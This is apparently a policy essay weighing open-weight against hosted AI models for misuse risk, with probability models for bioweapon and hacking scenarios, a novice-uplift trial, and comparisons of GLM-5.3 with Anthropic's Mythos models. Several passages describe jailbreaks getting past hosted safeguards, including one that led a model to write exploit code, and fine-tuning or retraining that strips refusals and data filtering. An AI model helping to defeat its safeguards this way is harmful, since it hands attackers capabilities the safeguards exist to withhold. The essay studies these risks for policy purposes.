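Just before the retirement, some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Others asked OpenAI to publish the weights. A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group argued in July 2026 that this would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated the model low-risk for hacking, biological weapons and autonomy. That assessment does not address the harm alleged in the lawsuits. If OpenAI published the weights,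 it could not redirect conversations between people in distress and private copies of the model.

### The US restriction on Anthropic's models

A government can also use a provider's power to withdraw a model, and lawful users then lose access along with everyone else. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

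The order called for a restriction, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality. The government lifted the controls 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and the model returned on 1 July. No government could have shut off an open-weight model overnight in this way.

The shutdown probably did not prevent much harm. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but its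 account is specific enough for others to check, whereas the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

Anthropic then repaired the safeguard with the new filter mentioned earlier. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so attackers using this technique lost little from the repair.

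The shutdown hurt lawful users more. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Resilient Cyber (2026), a newsletter for security professionals, argues that defenders lost more than attackers, because attackers could move to open models that nobody monitors. It also argues that open weights have a security advantage in continuity, since no government order can take away a model that a company runs itself. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that other countries may now avoid American AI because Washington could withhold it at will. The ability to withdraw a model is therefore a benefit only if whoever holds it uses reasonable judgement, though these harms don't prove that governments should never order a withdrawal.

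### What a host cannot undo

A host cannot retrieve an answer it has already given, so a customer who has saved working attack code will still have it after the host shuts down the model.

Stealing a model's weights is as irreversible as publishing them, because the host has no control over the thief's copy. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the danger of theft, because the company may still store its weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, so it will have to guard models that it no longer offers.

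Other developers can also copy a hosted model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. If their models did improve as a result, closing the companies' accounts did not undo the improvement. When the companies publish their models' weights, anyone can download the copied abilities, and nobody can recall those downloads.

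### Why repairs do most against repeated harm

Suppose a jailbreak leads to $100,000 of fraud a day. If the host repairs it after ten days, the fraud has cost $1 million, but the repair prevents another $35.5 million over the rest of the year. The host also learns that something is wrong from the first victims' complaints. With an open-weight model, the developer might respond to the same complaints by publishing a better version, but the swindlers would keep using the old one.

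A patch does much less against a single irreversible event. If the first sign of a jailbreak is an epidemic, a patch can only prevent a second attack. To prevent the first, the host has to learn of the weakness before an attacker uses it, for example from its own testers or an outside researcher. Anthropic now invites researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, though some customers dislike this.

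### Whether an open model becomes more dangerous with age

Nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model, so people may get better at misusing it over the years as jailbreaks and modified versions without safeguards accumulate. Developers have tried to make open models resist harmful fine-tuning, but researchers have reversed these protections with fewer than 100 training examples, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

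A developer can try to anticipate this, as OpenAI did with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. But those tests could only use methods known in 2025, and someone may find a better one in 2028. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who warns that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Better software around a model can also improve its results without changing its weights. Resilient Cyber describes an experiment in which the security company AISLE gave small, cheap open models some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. All eight models detected the best-known vulnerability. Recognising a flaw that another model has already found is probably much easier than searching a large program for it, but a good search program could narrow the gap by giving an old model one promising piece of code at a time.

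Defenders of open weights reply that society's defences also improve. A model published in 2026 may write the same phishing emails in 2029, but those emails will face newer spam filters. If the model can find a flaw in a common program, the program's owners can use a newer model to find and fix it. The Stimson Center argues that governments should focus on this kind of resilience, because dangerous abilities will spread whatever they do about access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also favours several layers of defence, including watermarks that help investigators trace AI-generated material to its source, although it accepts that skilled attackers can often get around them.

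The strength of this reply depends on how fast defenders can act. It is fairly convincing for software, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. But the Stimson Center concedes that the people who patch software often cannot keep up with the vulnerabilities already reported, and that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Hospitals and factories also run old systems that nobody updates, and an old model can still be used to attack them.

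The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people. It is weaker still for sexual images of real people. A social network can get better at removing them, but that does little for a teenager whose classmates have already seen the picture.

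## Rare catastrophic misuse: what can be stopped before the first success

The third premise of the parity reply is that a hosted model could assist a rare catastrophe. Anthropic, one of the leading hosts, acknowledged in mid-2026 that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The most capable hosted models may be able to help such groups more than any open model can. Whether hosting makes a catastrophe less likely therefore depends on what the host can do before anyone succeeds.

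### Why a long project gives a host more chances

Bans and patches do little against an engineered epidemic if the host learns of the misuse only after the epidemic has begun. But making a biological weapon takes months of planning, buying and laboratory practice, and someone who relies on a model throughout will come back to it many times. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate sessions and the host has a 20% chance of recognising the danger in each. The host then has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of noticing at least once, and a 67% chance of doing so by the fifth session. An expert who is stuck on a single step might need only one session, which would give the host a 20% chance of noticing.

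The 89% is probably too high, because the sessions are not independent. A host that mistakes the first session for ordinary research will tend to make the same mistake about the tenth. The host also has to act on what it notices, and OpenAI did not fully do so before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A developer has no chance of noticing sessions run on a private copy of its open model.

### The chance of at least one success

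We can add up the losses from fraud, but for a catastrophe we want the chance that at least one person succeeds. If N people try and each has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose 1,000 people try to cause an epidemic with an unguarded model in a given year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is about 1%. If hosting the same model cuts each person's chance tenfold, the overall chance falls to about 0.1%.

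Hosting helps less once success becomes easy, as the table shows for the same 1,000 people.

| Each person's chance with an unguarded model | At least one success, unguarded | At least one success, if hosting cuts each chance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

In the last row, the host still prevents nine in ten successes, but about one occurs on average, and one is enough for a catastrophe. A tenfold reduction is therefore valuable while weapons remain very hard to make, but it would be inadequate if models ever made them fairly easy to make.

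All these inputs are invented, and nobody has good replacements. No one counts the people who would like to start an epidemic, and their chance of success is a guess because there are so few past attempts. Righetti's estimate of a 1% yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, mentioned earlier, happens to match the first row, but the top of its range is nearly 90 times the bottom.

As in the earlier fraud example, the average doesn't show the difference between amateurs and experts. The risk in the first row would still be 1% if 990 of the 1,000 attackers had no chance of success and the other ten were trained biologists with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. Hosting could then reduce the risk only by lowering the chances of those ten. If they have the skill and patience to find a jailbreak, and the host's safeguards therefore only halve their chances, hosting lowers the risk to 0.5% rather than 0.1%.

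### When one failure removes everyone's protection

The tenfold reduction depends on the safeguards working. A host runs the same model and much the same filters for all its customers, so one fault can remove the protection for everyone at once. Somebody might publish a universal jailbreak, or an engineer might switch off a filter by mistake.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a failure during the year, and that if it happens, the 1,000 attackers have the same chances as with an unguarded model. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.28%. That is nearly three times the risk with safeguards that never fail, but still much less than the 1% risk without safeguards.

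More than two thirds of the 0.28% comes from the shared failure. Making the ordinary safeguards ten times stronger would only reduce the total to about 0.21%, while halving the chance of a shared failure would reduce it to 0.19%. A host that wants to prevent a catastrophe should therefore worry more about anything that could break all its safeguards at once than about the occasional answer that slips through.

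Quick repair also lowers the total, to about 0.12% if the failure lasts only a tenth of the year and the attackers' attempts are spread evenly. This estimate is optimistic, since an attacker who hears about the failure can hurry to get answers while it lasts and use them later.

A 20% chance of getting past a hosted model's safeguards can be plausible even though the UK AI Security Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, because a jailbreak that only a few testers know leaves the safeguards working against everyone else. With an open-weight model the chance is effectively 100%, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish a copy that anyone can use.

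SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, give some idea of how shared failures could begin. With the filters off, the first version refused almost no requests about dangerous DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Training had weakened a safeguard between one model and the next, and SecureBio found the problem about three weeks before public release. SecureBio warns against relying on the filters alone, since jailbreaks can get past them and hosts may switch them off for trusted users.

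That is why it helps to have several layers. If the filters and the model's own refusals each had an independent 20% chance of failing, and either alone was enough to keep the tenfold reduction, there would be a 4% chance that both failed, and the total risk would be about 0.14%. In practice, the same jailbreak may defeat both, so the benefit is smaller.

A host can also deliberately change the safeguards for all its customers at once. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many legitimate questions. Anthropic still blocked virology and toxicology work that could be turned to harm, so this was not a safeguard failure, and the change probably helped many biologists. But if Anthropic had misjudged what to allow, the mistake would have affected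 every customer.

Shared failures can also make a very capable hosted model riskier than a weaker open one. The hosted model in the example has a risk of 0.28%, which is higher than that of an open model that gives each attacker less than about a quarter as much help. This supports the parity reply, but releasing the stronger model's weights would still raise the risk from 0.28% to 1%.

### How dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are

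A safeguard failure matters only if the model can help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge this for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one (CB-1) if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one (CB-2) if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

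In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. Its *Transparency Hub* says the model does not reach the higher one. The company made the same judgement less confidently about the more capable Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, calling the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models and holding its view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

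Outsiders find these judgements hard to check. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 points to Anthropic's reliance on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. Anthropic had also updated that threshold by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Successive "not crossed" verdicts therefore don't necessarily mean that each model passed the same test.

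Still, the verdicts affect who can use which model. As with version 5, everyone can use Fable but only approved organisations can use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can now apply. If Anthropic later decided it had misjudged the model, it could tighten Fable's filters or stop approving applicants. The developer of an open-weight model has to get the judgement right before release.

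### A fair comparison: gpt-oss and o3

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is a good example of how to make that judgement. In August 2025 the company trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and then trained it on biology tasks relevant to weapons. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing.

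The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level in biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach that level either, and published the original model's weights.

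Most of these biology results compare the models' underlying abilities, because OpenAI also used a version of o3 that did not refuse and was not available to customers. OpenAI chose this version as an upper limit on what an attacker could obtain by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts.

Someone deciding whether open release adds risk needs a different comparison. The table shows what each possible pairing can tell us.

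| Open-weight model | Hosted model | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Safeguards removed | Which model is more dangerous if nothing protects it? |
| As released | As deployed | Which gives more help to a casual user who does not try to get round the safeguards? |
| Safeguards removed | As deployed, including attempts to jailbreak it | Which gives more help to a determined attacker? |

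The last row is the fair comparison for the tail-risk objection. An attacker can remove gpt-oss's refusals, so testing it with them intact would understate its risk. Testing o3 without its refusals overstates what an attacker could get from it, unless jailbreaks always work and take no effort. OpenAI's biology results therefore make gpt-oss look safer relative to o3 than it should. If an attacker could get only half of o3's ability through its safeguards, a slightly weaker model with no safeguards would be more useful to them.

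In the hacking tests, OpenAI did use the version of o3 that customers had. But this made little difference, since o3 refused only 0.7% of the test requests and gpt-oss refused none.

The test was probably too harsh on gpt-oss in another way. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm, but compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that it hadn't fine-tuned that way. On SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss beat one of DeepSeek's models by only three to five points, and the same fine-tuning might have closed that gap. OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities.

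In summer 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as having High capability in biology and offered it with safeguards. It released the open model gpt-oss only after concluding that the model was below that level even when modified. These different limits make sense only if open release carries more risk than hosting at the same level of capability.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

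The developers of several open biology models have kept viruses out of the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited such filtering to justify releasing their weights.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well data filtering works in models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, with and without the virus data.

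As its supporters hope, filtering weakened the models mainly on viral proteins. Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Filtered models got 99% of this improvement from size on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. But most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference.

The protection was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost ability by training the models further on the missing data, which cost $47 to $79 in computing in the most expensive case, although the cost rose with model size. An attacker would also need suitable data and the skill to use it, and getting from a model that predicts mutations well to a weapon would take much more work.

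Results for ordinary language models are similar. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, far more than it takes to remove trained refusals. But computing is cheap, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse this protection for under $100.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered the most hazardous content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering cut a model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%.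 This is useful, but most of the knowledge remained.

Hosts can also use filtering, and they may gain more from it. A customer who cannot train the model cannot restore the missing knowledge, so the protection would survive even if every jailbreak became public. But vaccine researchers lose the knowledge too. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. A company could then publish the reduced model and host the complete one for approved scientists. The reduced model would still have to withstand attempts to restore the removed knowledge.

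AI agents may make those attempts easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that they could help people remove safeguards from open biology models. They may also rebuild tools that their developers never published. When SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra, without biological safeguards, to reproduce published biology models from their papers, its versions reached 78% to 107% of the originals' performance. A hosted model could therefore help someone misuse an open model or recreate one that its owner had withheld. The host can try to block such requests, but they will look a lot like normal scientific programming.

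### The novice trial and the physical obstacles

Many people doubt that better answers from a chatbot would lead to weapons, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't provide. On this view, the physical work is the main obstacle, and neither open nor hosted models change the risk much.

The best evidence for this view is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

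Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to draw a conclusion from. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

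There were also signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

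The trial left out some of the physical obstacles. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately rather than completing a whole project. A real attacker would have a harder task, which strengthens the argument that physical work is the main difficulty. But real attackers might be trained biologists, have more than eight weeks, or work in a team. Hong and colleagues say their results are not suitable for estimating the worst case.

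The models are also old now. With its filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered about 61% of the questions it didn't refuse on SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Such scores can overstate practical help, as the trial suggests, because novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK Institute found that models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

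The physical obstacles probably keep the risk low for now. But they don't support parity, because they hinder every attacker, whichever kind of model is used. If they make success a hundred times harder in the earlier example, the open model's risk falls from 1% to 0.01% and the hosted model's from 0.28% to 0.0028%. The hosted model is still safer by the same proportion, but the gap shrinks from 0.72 to 0.0072 percentage points, and a regulator might reasonably decide that so small a gap no longer justifies the drawbacks of restricting open weights.

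This argument would be weaker if AI began to remove the obstacles. GovAI expects that automated laboratories may eventually do work that now needs trained people. DNA suppliers can check suspicious orders whichever model the customer has used, so better checks would reduce the risk from open and hosted models alike. The checks will need to keep improving, because GPT-6.2 Astra, without biological safeguards, scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of getting dangerous orders past them.

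## Allowing for substitutes: GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos-class models

A host's safeguards can work and still prevent little harm if the people it turns away can get the same help elsewhere. This became a practical problem for hacking in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model about as good at building attacks as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release four months earlier.

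### Three releases of similar hacking ability

After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. The attacker often has to combine several exploits to get through all the program's defences. Mythos Preview could do all of this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's ability to assemble complete attacks worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws.

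Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says the aim was to help secure the world's most critical software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). So in June Anthropic was relying on filters and bans to contain a hacking ability that it had contained in April by limiting who could use the model.

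| Model | Released | Who could use it | Main protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Anthropic's choice of customers |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anyone | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans |
| GLM-5.3 | Announced 14 August 2026, weights about two weeks later | Selected security partners, then anyone | Refusals, which users can remove |

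Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, then published them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of attacks.

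Mythos Preview had a hosted competitor long before it had an open one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Sceptics took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

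### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

In the most direct comparison, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance.

The models' safeguards differed far more than their abilities. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to criminals, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

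Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells guarded models and Z.ai gives away a competing one. It also chose the techniques, and it has probably defended its own models against simple attacks it knows about. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some independent support, because none of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The finding about ability is less convenient for Anthropic, because customers who learn that a free model performs almost as well as Mythos Preview have less reason to pay for Claude.

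The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues report that it found GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI has no product to sell, but it is an American agency judging a Chinese company. Its ranking supports Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 was a significant advance for open models. Because the ranking covers only open models, it can't confirm that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

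Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 is as good as Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give the following results.

| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
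| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

With four more hours, Mythos 5 completed another 66 tasks and GLM-5.3 only 25, so GLM-5.3 may be a poorer substitute for Mythos 5 on long projects than the CyberGym scores suggest.

Two outside groups both found that GLM-5.3 had improved but still had weaknesses. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but behind the leading hosted ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超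 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How many months open models lag behind

Several groups measure the gap between open and hosted models as a time lag. They find an earlier hosted model with about the same score as a new open one and count the months between them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. The longer tests are simulated company networks. The main one requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this second result because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders a real attacker might face.

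The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for general ability, and has a similar index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the hacking index to place GLM-5.3. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated how far open-weight models lag in general ability, using scores from another testing company, Artificial Analysis.

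| Measured by | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
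| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | about 3 months |

These figures do not form one trend, because the tests differ, but they suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. A lag can also change suddenly. In July, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

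The lag is roughly how long a host's controls can keep an ability scarce. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare. Nearly five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, and in that time Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a substantial benefit from a temporary restriction, though the public gains only once somebody fixes the flaws and people install the fixes.

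### The campaign example with a substitute

In the earlier campaign example, misusers caused $10 million of harm with an open model and about $0.6 million with a hosted one, so hosting appeared to prevent $9.4 million of harm. That calculation assumed that people who were refused or banned gave up.

Suppose instead that 80% of the prevented harm moves to an equally capable open model. This adds about $7.5 million, and the total rises from $0.6 million to $8.1 million. In general, if H is the harm with hosting alone, O is the harm with an open model, and s is the share of the prevented harm that moves, then:

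total harm = H + s × (O − H)

| Share of prevented harm that moves | Campaigns (100 uses at $10) | Single uses (1 use at $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.6 million | $3.0 million |
| 20% | $2.5 million | $4.4 million |
| 50% | $5.3 million | $6.5 million |
| 80% | $8.1 million | $8.6 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $10 million |

Substitution reduces the benefit of hosting most where the host's controls had been working best. With no substitute, hosting prevents $9.4 million of harm from campaigns and $7 million from single uses. At 80% substitution, those figures fall to $1.9 million and $1.4 million.

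The 80% is invented, and the true share must vary a lot between kinds of misusers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that they could gain much more from a private AI agent that helps with many tasks. Criminals like these have good reasons to switch even before a host bans them, while someone who misuses a chatbot on impulse may not bother.

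GLM-5.3 is also too large for most people to run at home, because its 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. But a misuser can afford to rent a server. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

People do less harm with a weaker substitute. If the open model were only half as useful to the people who switched, the $7.5 million in harm would fall to about $3.8 million and the total would be $4.4 million. Hosting would still prevent more than half of the original $10 million. The difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 on exploits therefore matters, and a host's controls prevent more harm on its newest models than on those that open developers have already matched.

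The calculation also leaves out the host's loss of the ability to warn victims when misusers move to a private copy. Anthropic was able to alert the organisations attacked in the espionage campaign of September 2025 because the attackers were using Claude. If the same group had used GLM-5.3 on its own servers, the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

Some writers conclude that governments should stop trying to control access. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. SecureWorld's *Alert* argues that GLM-5.2 had already undermined the restrictions on Mythos. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, while the US government's order was keeping Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Ten days later the government restored access to Mythos 5 for about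 100 vetted American organisations, but by then anyone could download GLM-5.2.

According to SecureWorld's headline, though, GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding bugs, which is the easier part of hacking. In broader tests that July, both AISI and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its hacking ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The restrictions therefore still limited access to abilities that were hard to get elsewhere in June, but by September they made much less difference.

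### The same argument applied to open release

Defenders of open weights can argue that a host's controls achieve little because users can switch to an open model. But the $7.5 million in the example is also the marginal harm of publishing that open model, since the total would otherwise have stayed at $0.6 million. A developer can't claim both that its release adds no risk and that it makes everyone else's safeguards pointless.

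The result changes if hosted models are badly guarded, because open release then has a lower marginal risk. Suppose that the only hosted service stops one misuser in ten and bans nobody. Campaigns on it cause $9 million of harm, so an equally capable open model could add at most the $1 million that the service prevents, or $0.8 million if 80% of that harm moved to the open model. Open models also lower the value of hosted controls.

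This is the best version of the parity reply, but it only works where a hosted model with lax controls has the relevant ability. It works fairly well for sexualised images of adults, which Grok was producing on a mass scale without anyone needing to download a model. It works less well for advanced hacking in August 2026, because Anthropic was guarding Fable 5 closely and restricting Mythos 5 to approved customers. An attacker who could not get past those controls gained a good deal from GLM-5.3.

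Considering each side's excuse separately can also make things worse. A host might drop an expensive filter because open models make it useless, and an open developer might then publish a stronger model because hosts have become lax. This is the "boiling frog" problem again, and the total could rise from $0.6 million to $10 million.

The order of releases also matters, because a new model's marginal risk excludes harm from weights already in circulation. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 had done better than GLM-5.2 in joint tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Because Kimi K3 was already available, GLM-5.3 added less risk than its ability alone would suggest.

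A developer may also argue that a competitor would soon have released something similar. If the $7.5 million is a yearly figure and the competitor was three months away, publishing first added about $1.9 million. Subtracting the rest is reasonable when the competitor's plans are public. The argument is much weaker if developers are guessing each other's plans, because they may then all publish earlier than any of them would have alone.

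### Lambert and "Black October"

The release of GLM-5.3 let both sides check their predictions. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that such warnings looked wrong.

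Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes one section of the earlier post. Lambert had seen little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. Lambert expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would accelerate an existing problem rather than create a new kind of danger.

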